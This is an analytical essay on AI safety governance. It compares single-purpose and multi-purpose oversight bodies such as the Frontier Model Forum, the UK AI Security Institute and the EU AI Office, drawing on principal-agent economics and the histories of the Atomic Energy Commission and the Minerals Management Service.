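# Single-purpose and multi-purpose institutions for AI safety research and oversight

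## The bodies that do joint AI safety work, and what a mandate is

Since the mid-2010s, AI developers, governments and charities have set up joint bodies to study the risks of advanced AI and, less often, to check how the companies that build it handle those risks. Some of these bodies have safety as their only goal. Others also promote the AI industry or take up a wide range of social questions, from jobs to fairness. People who design and fund such bodies disagree about which arrangement works better, partly because they don't always mean the same thing by a "narrow" body. A body can be narrow in its goals, in its activities, or in the risks and companies it covers.

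### Frontier developers, and why they do some safety work together

Most of this activity concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because that level keeps rising, anyone who writes a law or a membership rule around it has to define "frontier" by something measurable. Legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in EU law and ten times higher, 10^26, in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

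The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large developers control and fund, defines frontier models by performance instead. In its *Our mission*, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition loose to include more organisations with something to contribute.

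Developers do much of their safety work alone, testing their own models and writing their own internal rules. But they share some problems. A trick that gets one chatbot to give forbidden instructions (a "jailbreak") often works on a rival's chatbot too. And if every company designs its own test of, for example, whether a model helps with biological weapons, nobody can compare the results.

Competitive pressure is also part of the reason developers do joint safety work, meaning safety research, testing, standard-setting or information-sharing that competitors do together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed by July 2026, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate change of pace. One signatory, John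 Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, adds that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. If the signatories are right about the pressure, and they are describing their own workplaces, a precaution that takes time is unattractive to a company that adopts it alone, but much less so if its rivals adopt it too.

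### Research and oversight

Safety research produces knowledge about what a model can do, how to test it, and how to make it refuse a dangerous request, but nobody has to act on the results. Oversight means checking what developers do against a standard, with some consequence if they don't meet it.

Work on biological risk shows the difference between research and oversight. The non-profit SecureBio was doing research when it built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether an AI model could help a malicious person do dangerous laboratory work. The test has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many of them with original photographs and micrographs. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds, which describes the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum's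 *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists both pieces of work and presents the brief as a record of emerging consensus in the industry. The test is a way to measure capabilities and the brief is the beginning of a standard, but neither provides two other things that oversight would need, which are a right for somebody outside the company to run the test on the actual model, and a penalty or prohibition for a company that releases a model that crosses the threshold.

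Several kinds of organisation work along this line between knowledge and compulsion, and discussions of AI governance often run them together.

- A trade association belongs to the companies of one industry, lives on their dues and promotes their common interests, usually by lobbying among other things.
- A research funder pays outside scientists and does little or no research of its own.
- A standards body writes technical norms that companies may adopt and that legislators may later make binding.
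- A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes under a government supervisor.
- A government institute studies a technology on public money and gives advice, without power to compel anyone.
- A regulator has legal power to demand information from companies and to punish or stop those that break the rules.

Government institutes came first in AI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate models, which means giving a model tasks to learn how capable it is at, for example, cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse.

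At the end of 2026, most regulators dedicated to frontier AI were still only planned. In November the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI companies. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, says that a new regulator would enforce the rules, with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. The announcement came without draft legislation, a starting date or a threshold for which companies are covered, but it is clear enough that the regulator would act on what the institute finds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, one of them still a discussion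 draft, that would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

A self-regulatory organisation for AI is also at the planning stage. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the body would have no government oversight and that the hoped-for launch was at the end of the year or in early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, who had not independently verified the story, adds that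 the new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet set out what it could do to a company that ignored it, and if it could do nothing, it would be only a standards body.

### Three questions about a mandate

We can learn who controls a body and what force it has from the kind of body it is, but we learn much less about its purpose. The mandate defines that purpose through the goals the body's founders have given it, the functions it performs, and the subjects and actors it covers.

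Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, offers a useful place to start. Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, was writing for people who would set up government institutions for AI, and she took the design of such an institution apart into its purpose, its "geography" (who takes part and how far its jurisdiction reaches) and its capacity (its staff and infrastructure). Purpose gets most of her attention. She breaks it down into four roles:

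- A coordinator brings together efforts that others are already making, as the G20 does for states.
- An analyser collects information and draws conclusions from it.
- A developer (of policy, that is, not of AI) turns such conclusions into proposals that decision-makers are likely to adopt.
- An investigator checks whether companies or governments keep to the rules.

Real institutions will usually mix these roles, as Stix acknowledges. For instance, a body that both writes a measure and checks compliance with it knows exactly what compliance looks like, while a separate investigator would have to keep getting that expertise elsewhere. She also thinks investigators are mainly useful once rules become binding rather than voluntary. Their effect then depends heavily on whether they can demand internal documents or must rely on what the company chooses to share.

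These roles are about what a body does, and they leave open what it does it for. Amnesty International and the European Court of Auditors are both on Stix's list of investigators; one watches over human rights and the other over the spending of EU taxpayers' money. Similarly, a coordinator might bring AI companies together to agree on tests for bioweapons risk, or to agree on a plan for boosting exports. Stix's "purpose" covers overall goals as well as scope of work, so for a comparison of mandates it helps to pull the two apart, and to add the part of her "geography" that concerns who takes part. That leaves three questions to put to any body:

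- **Goals:** how many ends does it serve, and can they conflict?
- **Functions:** how many different things does it do in their service?
- **Scope:** how wide a range of risks does it deal with, and how wide a range of members or companies does it cover?

Whether a body is single-purpose or multi-purpose depends only on its goals. A single-purpose body has one overriding goal, here AI safety, however many functions it performs for that goal. A multi-purpose body has two or more goals that can conflict, such as safety and the growth of the industry. Goals define the distinction because they change the kind of decision that staff face. If staff with one goal must choose between, say, funding a laboratory and writing a testing standard, they are choosing a means, and they can at least try to settle the choice by asking which would reduce risk more. When two goals conflict, somebody has to decide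 how much of one to give up for the other, and technical expertise cannot settle that.

Adding functions to an institution has drawbacks. Stix suggests that a large institution may adapt to new problems more slowly than a network of small ones, though she also sees savings in combining the work in one institution. These drawbacks are ordinary organisational problems, and a single-purpose body can have many of them too.

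The distinction matters when reading criticism of existing bodies. IAPS reports that some analysts fault the early government institutes for specialising too much, and so neglecting national competitiveness and innovation, or fairness and bias. I would be cautious about treating this as a single complaint.

Adding competitiveness would give an institute a second goal, which can conflict with safety. For example, delaying a model's release by three months for more tests makes it less competitive but probably safer. Adding fairness could simply widen the range of harms the institute studies, in which case it would still have a single purpose.

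Four bodies show how the answers can vary. One is the Frontier Model Forum, discussed above. The Partnership on AI is an older non-profit that brings companies together with academics, civil society and media organisations. *Our purpose*, a text from the Frontier Model Forum's first months, praises the Partnership as a multi-stakeholder effort serving the broader AI community. The UK AI Security Institute is the current name of the British government institute, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission.

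| Body | Goals | Functions | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | One declared goal: the safety and security of frontier AI | Best practices and support for standards; science; information-sharing | Severe risks to public safety and security; six member companies |
| Partnership on AI | Several: AI that benefits people and society, with safety as one aim among others | Convening, research, guidance | Many social questions, including work, media and fairness; companies, academics and civil society |
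| UK AI Security Institute | One: the safety and security of advanced AI | Research and testing, guidelines, cooperation; no regulatory powers | Serious risks from advanced AI; no member companies |
| EU AI Office | Two: it supervises AI and also promotes its development and use | Enforcement, support for standards and codes, coordination | Wide range of risks; all companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |

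The UK institute has a narrow goal and fairly broad functions. The Forum is much the same, but far fewer companies have a say in it than in the Partnership on AI. The Partnership is harder to classify. It makes more sense to call it multi-purpose, because safety work there has to compete with other aims for money and attention, although one could call "AI that benefits society" a single goal.

### The constitution of the Frontier Model Forum

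Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They named Chris Meserole its executive director that October, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These dates come from the Forum's running list, *Publications*, which by September 2026 also included 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Such documents seem to be most of what the Forum produces.

The Forum's three "core mandates" are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. In the terms used above, these are functions, and all three serve one goal, which Meserole calls a "singular mission". The Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. A March 2025 agreement governs what information its members share about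 these threats. The Forum also manages a research fund, the AI Safety Fund.

The Forum is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which grants tax exemption to associations of companies that promote the common interests of a line of business and do not pay out profits to their members. Charities come under section 501(c)(3), which limits how much they may lobby. Business leagues have no such limit, and many trade associations lobby heavily. The Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying". Its founders therefore chose this rule, and its members could presumably drop it.

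The Forum's rule against lobbying is also narrower than it may sound. The Forum has sent five sets of comments to US government bodies since September 2024, including a response on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Meserole gave evidence to a House of Representatives subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). US law generally doesn't count testimony or answers to official requests for comment as lobbying, so none of this breaks the rule, but it does give the Forum a voice in policy. The rule also covers only the Forum, so each member remains free to lobby on its own account.

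A company that wants to join has to satisfy conditions of three sorts, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out:

- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a record on safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
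- It must take part in the Forum's activities and commit to at least three years of financial support.

A company could not honestly meet the safety conditions without a process capable of stopping a release, but the conditions set no standard for when the company should use it. They are also conditions of entry, with no stated procedure for checking members again later or expelling one, so the Forum falls well short of a self-regulatory organisation.

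Member fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If all six companies paid equally, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one year and 61% in the other, and administration accounted for most of the rest.

An operating board of members' representatives oversees the director. The Frontier Model Forum lists six people on the board, one from each member company and none from outside. Four work in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are a director at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Judging by their titles, none of the six runs a safety research team.

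The founders planned for some outside influence, and in 2023 they promised to set up an advisory board within months to help guide strategy. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still promised a board with leaders from academia and civil society, but the September 2026 version doesn't mention one. It is unclear whether the members abandoned the plan or only stopped advertising it. Over the same two years, the stated research function changed from advancing "independent research and science" to advancing "the science" of safety and security. Both edits suggest less emphasis on outside influence and independence, though the loss of one adjective is weak evidence.

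Otherwise, there was little visible change in how the Frontier Model Forum ran in 2026. Its announcements up to September include no new members or departures after Amazon and Meta joined, and the director and the form of the board stayed the same. By March it had added a workstream on AI and nuclear risks to those on biology, cyber threats, security and company safety frameworks. Late in the year it opened a draft framework on jailbreaks to public comment until 21 December, and said it would review feedback from outside experts "in consultation with our members".

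This makes the Forum hard to place in a comparison of mandates. Its declared goal makes it a single-purpose body, but the companies that fund it and fill its board also need to sell products, satisfy investors and compete with one another. Stix's account of coordinators fits the Forum well, although she had governments in mind. She writes that a coordinator is either independent of its members or consists of them, and that in both cases it will "only amplify" the interest they share. She also expects the first members to set its focus.

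If that is right, the Forum should work well on questions where all six companies gain from more safety, and avoid questions where one of them stands to lose. Such avoidance is hard to detect from outside, because a topic that the board never takes up leaves no document. The topics it does take up are only weak evidence. In February 2026, the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs against the owner's wishes. The companies have a good safety reason to care about this, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, and an obvious commercial reason, since it may take the original's customers. The choice of topic is equally consistent with a body that cares only about safety and one that works on safety where doing so benefits its members commercially.

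So if the Forum falls short, the cause may be who controls it rather than its narrow goal, and if it does well, the narrow goal may be only part of the reason. The UK institute is the natural comparison because it has a similar goal and no member companies, but the comparison is imperfect because the institute also has public money and government backing.

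## The argument for a narrow mandate

The usual case for a single-purpose safety body doesn't depend on anybody being corrupt or careless. The worry is that a body that has to deliver both safety and something else will tend to deliver the something else, because outsiders can see it and reward it. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Safety is harder to measure than the goals it usually competes with, such as growth.
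2. A body that pursues both will favour the goal that outsiders can measure.
3. Separating the two goals costs less than it gains.

Economists have worked out the second premise in some detail. The other two depend much more on the industry and the kind of harm, so a defender of narrow mandates has to argue for both premises case by case.

### Can anyone measure safety?

An agency that promotes an industry can count licences, investment or tax revenue each year. A safety agency's main results are the accidents it prevents, which are harder to count. Suppose a careful regulator holds the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and a careless one lets it rise to 2%. The careful regulator has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, but the careless one still has an 82% chance. After such a decade, a legislature can hardly tell which kind of regulator it has.

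Testing might do better than waiting for accidents, and a good deal of AI safety work consists of building tests. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that nobody yet has a settled science of assessing frontier models. Two of them held senior AI posts in the US government, Elham Tabassi as chief AI adviser at its standards institute and Vinh Nguyen as chief AI officer at the National Security Agency. Models reach the top of a benchmark, which then no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Test results come without a statement of how uncertain they are. And a model's certificate loses its value once the developer changes the model.

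Some of this difficulty comes with any public goal. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) points out that having several goals isn't a problem in itself. An agency could run on a formula, much as a company runs on profit, if someone could measure each goal and state how much it counts. In practice nobody can do either. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to curb pollution at a "reasonable" cost to industry, and what is reasonable depends on the available technology, unemployment and even the state of the atmosphere. Public agencies are also hard to judge by comparison. Shareholders can compare the managers of General Motors with those of Ford, but a country has only one tax office. An AI safety institute likewise has only foreign counterparts for comparison.

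Still, the premise isn't true of safety everywhere. Airlines fly so often that aviation regulators can measure safety by counting accidents and near misses. In drug regulation, the harm from unsafe drugs is easier to see than the harm from delay. Patients harmed by a bad drug can be identified and may sue, while patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier usually don't know it. If the argument is right, the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve drugs both safely and quickly, should tend to be too cautious, and critics have long accused it of this.

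The first premise therefore holds better for rare catastrophes than for frequent, smaller harms, and AI safety includes both. A laboratory can measure fairly well how often jailbreaks succeed, but it has far less evidence for estimating the chance that a future model will help someone cause an epidemic.

### Ten units of effort

The standard model behind the second premise comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal (an employer, say, or a parliament) depends on an agent (an employee or an agency) whose effort it can't see directly, so it rewards measured results. Most older models gave the agent a single task. When the agent has several, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward affects how it divides its attention as well as how hard it works. They illustrate this with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.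 Opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test.

Suppose a body's staff have 10 units of effort to divide between safety and promoting the industry, and find a unit of either equally tiring. Their superiors reward measured results with money, career advancement or a bigger budget, which can all be counted in points. A unit of promotion earns 3 points and a unit of safety earns 2. Staff who put everything into promotion get 30 points, an even split gets them 25, and putting everything into safety gets them 20. Because they gain a point for each unit they move from safety to promotion, they end up putting no effort into safety.

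Staff will work on both safety and promotion only if the two rewards are equal. They then don't mind how their work is divided and are willing to follow instructions, for example to spend six units on safety and four on promotion.

The obvious fix is to raise the safety reward to 3 points as well, and the obstacle is noise. A measured result is partly effort and partly luck. Say that luck typically moves the safety score by 10 units in a year and the promotion score by only 1. With a reward of 3 points per unit, the safety part of people's income then swings by about 30 points, as much as they expect to earn from all their work. Most people dislike such a gamble and want compensation for it. In the model this compensation is ½*r*α²σ², where α is the reward per unit, σ is the typical size of the luck (its standard deviation) and *r* is how strongly the staff dislike risk. With *r* at 0.1,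 the figures are:

| Reward per unit | Expected reward for 10 units | Cost of risk, safety score (σ = 10) | Cost of risk, promotion score (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.01 |

A body that only promotes the industry can offer a reward of 3 points per unit, and offsetting the risk this creates takes less than half a point. If the body must also produce safety, it has to reward both tasks equally. At 3 points per unit, offsetting the risk from noise in the safety score alone then takes 45 points, so its superiors do better to reduce both rewards.

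Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if one task is essential but nobody can measure it at all, the best reward for the other task can be zero, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would earn it by skimping on care and helpful advice, which nobody can measure. Fixed pay still gets work done in their model, because people willingly do a certain amount (the 10 units in the example), but the principal loses the extra effort that a strong reward would have produced.

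Splitting the jobs recovers some of that effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers and many small tasks. In the best arrangement, each task belongs to only one worker. One worker takes all the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak rewards and a lighter workload, and the other takes the easy ones with strong rewards. Similarly, a government could offer strong rewards at a promotion agency and leave safety to a separate agency on steady pay, where staff would have no better-rewarded task to turn to.

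This is the core of the case for a narrow mandate, but it supports less than it seems to. The model sorts tasks by how well they can be measured, not by the goal they serve, so even a body whose only goal is safety will have some tasks that are easy to measure and some that are hard to measure. It can count the evaluations it has published, but not the dangers it would have found by looking somewhere less fashionable. If its funders reward published evaluations, it will probably produce those, however narrow its goal.

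The model also assumes that work on one task makes the other more burdensome. If the tasks help each other, a reward for the measurable one can increase effort on both. This may matter for AI, since people who have trained a large model presumably find it easier to test one. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that they exaggerate how freely anyone can regroup tasks, and that output and quality can't always be assigned to different people. The evidence they cite comes from companies. Electronics firms, for instance, tend to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when one person's sales are hard to measure. That fits the theory, but selling components is quite different from regulating reactors or AI models.

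Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results applies to mandates better than their result on splitting jobs does. An employer can get more of a hard-to-measure task by rewarding it or by taking away the alternatives. They find that the harder the main job is to measure, the more outside activities an employer should forbid. They have in mind private business, such as personal phone calls during office hours. An activity's value has little to do with whether the employer should ban it, because the main danger is that it would absorb too much time. By the same reasoning, a parliament could value AI exports highly and still forbid its safety institute to promote them.

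### From firms to government agencies

Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that this reasoning also applies to government agencies, even though their staff rarely earn a bonus for each licence they issue. He concedes that Congress can't adjust incentives as finely as a company can, partly because civil service rules protect jobs and salaries. But Congress can cut or raise an agency's budget, summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, or shrink its jurisdiction, and the president can remove political appointees. Biber thinks agencies respond to these blunter incentives by neglecting goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones.

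He stresses that this is different from capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. This problem can arise even if officials want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress can't be sure of that and has to judge them by measured results.

Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and also protect wildlife. Timber production is easier to measure than the protection of rare animals, which are hard even to find. There is evidence that, as timber became more valuable, the Service reopened some land it had closed to commercial logging. Congress responded with the Wilderness Act of 1964, which took away the Service's power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

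In principle, the Service could have avoided this problem by developing better measures of wildlife. Biber finds that its staff's training and habits got in the way, because they had long thought of themselves as timber producers. Measures of AI safety are also very immature. Improving them requires people who want to do that work, and a body that exists mainly to promote AI may not hire them.

But Biber also raises the possibility that the Forest Service was doing what Congress really wanted, whatever the statute said, since Congress kept asking for higher timber sales. In that case the problem lies with Congress, and redesigning the agency won't fix it.

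### Clear missions and careers

If strong rewards for safety are too risky, people in a safety body need another reason to work hard. Tirole finds one in their careers. Officials care about promotion, re-election or a later job in the private sector, so they want to look capable to the people who decide whether they get it.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, model the incentives of government officials and find that multiple missions weaken them. Results are a clearer sign of an official's talent when outsiders know what she was trying to do. If an official who works on both safety and exports has a poor year for safety, outsiders can't tell whether she lacks talent or spent the year on exports, so hard work does less for her reputation. The effect is worse if the mission is "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which goals the agency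 is pursuing. Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that agencies with several missions get less autonomy, which would be a serious drawback for a body whose job includes publishing unwelcome results.

They also find that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives and that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. Nguyen and colleagues want something similar for AI, with stable careers for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest, so that people don't treat the work as a step towards a job at a frontier company.

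A clear mission also affects who applies. Besley and Ghatak (2003), in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services*, argue that public services become more productive when motivated workers can join organisations whose mission they share. An engineer who is worried about AI accidents might well accept a lower salary at a body that works only on preventing them, but hesitate to join one that could reassign her to unrelated work such as export promotion.

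A clear mission is not necessarily a good one. Tirole warns that rational officials might settle on any of several missions, not necessarily the one that would serve society best. He adds that a composite mission, such as balancing two goals, may not suit the officials' own interests even when society needs it. Clarity makes people work harder at whatever mission they have, which helps a safety body only if its founders have defined safety sensibly. A body that works hard on the wrong risks isn't obviously better than a distracted one.

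### What separation costs

According to Biber, splitting an agency is the remedy that economists and political scientists propose most often, but he expects it to have quite a limited role. His example is public land. Separate agencies could manage logging, mining, grazing and recreation, but they would all be making decisions about the same hillside. They would have to coordinate constantly, or the government would need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would have all the conflicting goals that the split was supposed to remove.

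The release date of a frontier model affects both safety and sales, and two agencies can't each set their own date. Giving the two goals to separate agencies therefore moves the trade-off up to a minister, a legislature or a court.

Tirole suggests that governments may do well to employ advocates for particular causes, much as a court hears a lawyer for each side, because each advocate has a reason to look for information that favours its cause. A minister who hears a safety agency and an industry ministry disagree learns more than one who gets a single recommendation from an agency that has struck the compromise in private. I think this is the best argument for a separate safety agency, because the facts in favour of caution are the ones most likely to go missing.

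A government can also get some of that benefit without splitting anything. Biber describes two cheaper arrangements:

- In the "agency as lobbyist" model, a second agency comments on what the first one does but can't stop it.
- In the "agency as regulator" model, the second agency can block the decision. US wildlife officials, for instance, check whether other agencies' projects would drive an endangered species to extinction.

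Stronger powers make the second agency more likely to protect the neglected goal, but they also increase what everybody spends on disputes and litigation. The third premise should therefore be tested by whether splitting the agency works better than these alternatives, as well as better than leaving a conflicted agency alone.

Stix observes that institutions are difficult to change once they exist, which suggests that a government can separate goals much more easily at the start than twenty years later. Nguyen and colleagues also want separation from the start, but of functions rather than goals. They would have different organisations write the safety specifications, maintain the shared testing equipment and carry out the evaluations, with no company funding for the specifications. All three organisations could serve the single goal of safety, so this proposal is compatible with a narrow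 mandate but is not an argument for one.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The classic American case of separation is the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 it had to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and also license reactors and keep them safe, in addition to its older work on nuclear weapons. The regulatory staff had their own director from 1961, but the division that developed new reactors controlled the money for safety research. By the late 1960s that division's priority was the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses, and safety research on ordinary reactors suffered.

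The consequences became public in the early 1970s. Small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. Long hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted its rules on emergency cooling. This fits the multitask model fairly well, because new reactors were visible achievements and no American power plant had yet had an accident that would have shown the value of the neglected research.

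Biber recounts that critics claimed the conflict between development and safety made the Atomic Energy Commission a poor regulator. Congress split the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to what later became the Department of Energy. Another motive for the split was that the Nixon administration wanted a large energy research agency and faster reactor licensing after the 1973 oil embargo.

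The new regulator got its own research office, so the people who promoted reactors no longer controlled the funding for the safety research that regulators relied on. This structural gain is probably the part of the history that matters most to anyone designing a research body for AI.

It is much harder to say whether the split made reactors safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975 with largely the same regulatory staff. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential inquiry found traces of the old promotional attitude among the regulators. Big changes in operator training, control rooms and emergency planning followed the accident rather than the split. American utilities also stopped ordering reactors at about that time, so the new commission never had to regulate during a boom like the one its predecessor had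 promoted.

Later critics had the opposite complaint, that the commission was too slow and cautious. In 2024, fifty years after removing promotion from the regulator's mandate, Congress restored a little of it by instructing the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated the safety of their offshore rigs. The royalties and other payments came to billions of dollars a year.

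In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found serious failures at BP and its contractors. It also concluded that the Minerals Management Service had long put revenue ahead of safety, and that its staff lacked the resources and expertise to keep up with drilling in ever deeper water.

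Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a split within a month of the explosion. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, one new bureau took over leasing and another took over safety and environmental enforcement.

In October 2010 the government tightened its requirements for well design and blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, and made companies adopt safety management systems that had previously been voluntary. This happened a year before leasing and safety were separated, so public anger about the spill seems a likelier cause than the reorganisation. The separate safety bureau issued a tougher rule on well control in 2016 but relaxed parts of it in 2019, under an administration that wanted more drilling, so a narrower mandate evidently didn't protect it from political pressure.

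### Carrigan's challenge

Christopher Carrigan, a professor of public policy at George Washington University, makes the most thorough case against blaming agencies' failures on their structure in his book *Structured to Fail?* (2017). According to a Cato Institute review, he surveys three agencies with well-known failures: the Minerals Management Service; the Federal Reserve before the 2008 financial crisis, when its duties covered inflation, employment and bank supervision; and the Japanese nuclear safety agency at the time of the Fukushima accident, when it had to both promote and oversee nuclear power.

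Three disasters can't show that combined mandates cause disasters, because people rarely write books about multi-purpose agencies that perform adequately. Carrigan therefore also compared regulators that have other functions with specialised agencies across the US government. He used the scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes in the 2000s with its Program Assessment Rating Tool, which covered their purpose, planning, management and results. The regulators with combined functions did worse on average.

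That finding appears to support a narrow mandate, but conflict between goals is only one possible explanation for it. Agencies with several jobs may have vaguer goals, so that neither staff nor overseers know what counts as success. They may also coordinate their parts badly. And politicians don't combine functions at random. If they tend to do so in areas where the public wants contradictory things, these agencies would struggle under any structure. The rating tool also gave marks for having a clear purpose and measurable targets, so an agency with several vague goals lost marks regardless of what it had achieved.

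Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service more strongly challenges the usual explanation, which blames the agency's failures on a conflict between revenue and safety. The staff who collected revenue and those who oversaw offshore drilling worked in separate parts of the organisation. The most notorious scandal, in which officials accepted gifts from oil companies, centred on a revenue office in Colorado. It's hard to see how the revenue staff's interest in royalties would have influenced the drilling inspections.

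Leasing and safety regulation were much closer together, and Carrigan finds a real conflict there between developing oil and protecting people and the sea. But he argues that the Service struck roughly the balance that politicians and the public wanted. Congress had cut royalties on deep-water wells in 1995 to encourage drilling, and in 2008 it let a long-standing ban on drilling off much of the coast lapse. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama announced plans to open further areas. The industry's technology was changing quickly, which pushed the regulator to cooperate with companies that knew more than it did. Offshore wells had also gone a long time without a major spill in American waters. If Carrigan is right, a separate safety bureau answering to the same politicians and knowing less than the industry would probably have made similar mistakes. The relaxed rule of 2019 is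 at least consistent with that.

The simplest reply in defence of narrow mandates is that one agency can be an exception, and Carrigan's own comparison still finds that specialised agencies do better on average. This argument has some force, but less than it would if governments assigned functions to agencies at random.

A better reply is that putting two functions in separate offices doesn't give them separate goals. The revenue and safety staff of the Minerals Management Service worked under one director, who had limited time and one budget to defend. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff had its own director, but safety research was still neglected because its funding went through the division that built reactors. To judge whether separation inside an agency is enough, we should look at budgets and appointments, since having offices in different cities is only weak evidence.

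An institution's structure also affects how easily politicians can influence it. When one agency is responsible for both safety and growth, a minister who prefers growth can pressure it privately, and the agency can describe the result as a reasonable balance. Overruling a body responsible only for safety is more likely to result in a rewritten rule or a public dispute. The politicians may still win, as they did in 2019, but people can see that they did and object.

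Carrigan persuades me that splitting the Minerals Management Service in, say, 2005 probably wouldn't have prevented the spill. Structure may still matter in general, but his evidence does mean that nobody should expect a narrow mandate to make an agency much more cautious than the people above it will accept.

### The EU AI Office

The same question applies to the EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The Office supports European research and helps companies adopt AI, but it also supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market.

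As the argument predicts, progress in promoting AI is easier to measure than progress in making it safe. The EU has a target for three in four businesses to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030, and officials can also count supercomputers and euros invested. On safety, they can count the documents they have requested and the models they have evaluated, but these counts only measure activity, and nobody has a figure for how much less likely a disaster has become.

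The Office's mission is also somewhat fuzzy, in the sense of Dewatripont and colleagues. The AI Act aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. If the Office handles a case gently, outsiders can't easily tell whether it saw little danger, lacked the staff to find any, or was worried about European competitiveness.

Safety work at the Office has some protection. The Office opened with one unit for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance, both separate from its units for innovation and robotics. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. The panel can't compel the Office to act, so it is close to Biber's "agency as lobbyist". These arrangements are cheaper than a second agency, and they let the people who enforce the rules learn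 from colleagues who work with developers. But the units share a director and a parent department, and this kind of internal separation failed to protect safety research at the Atomic Energy Commission.

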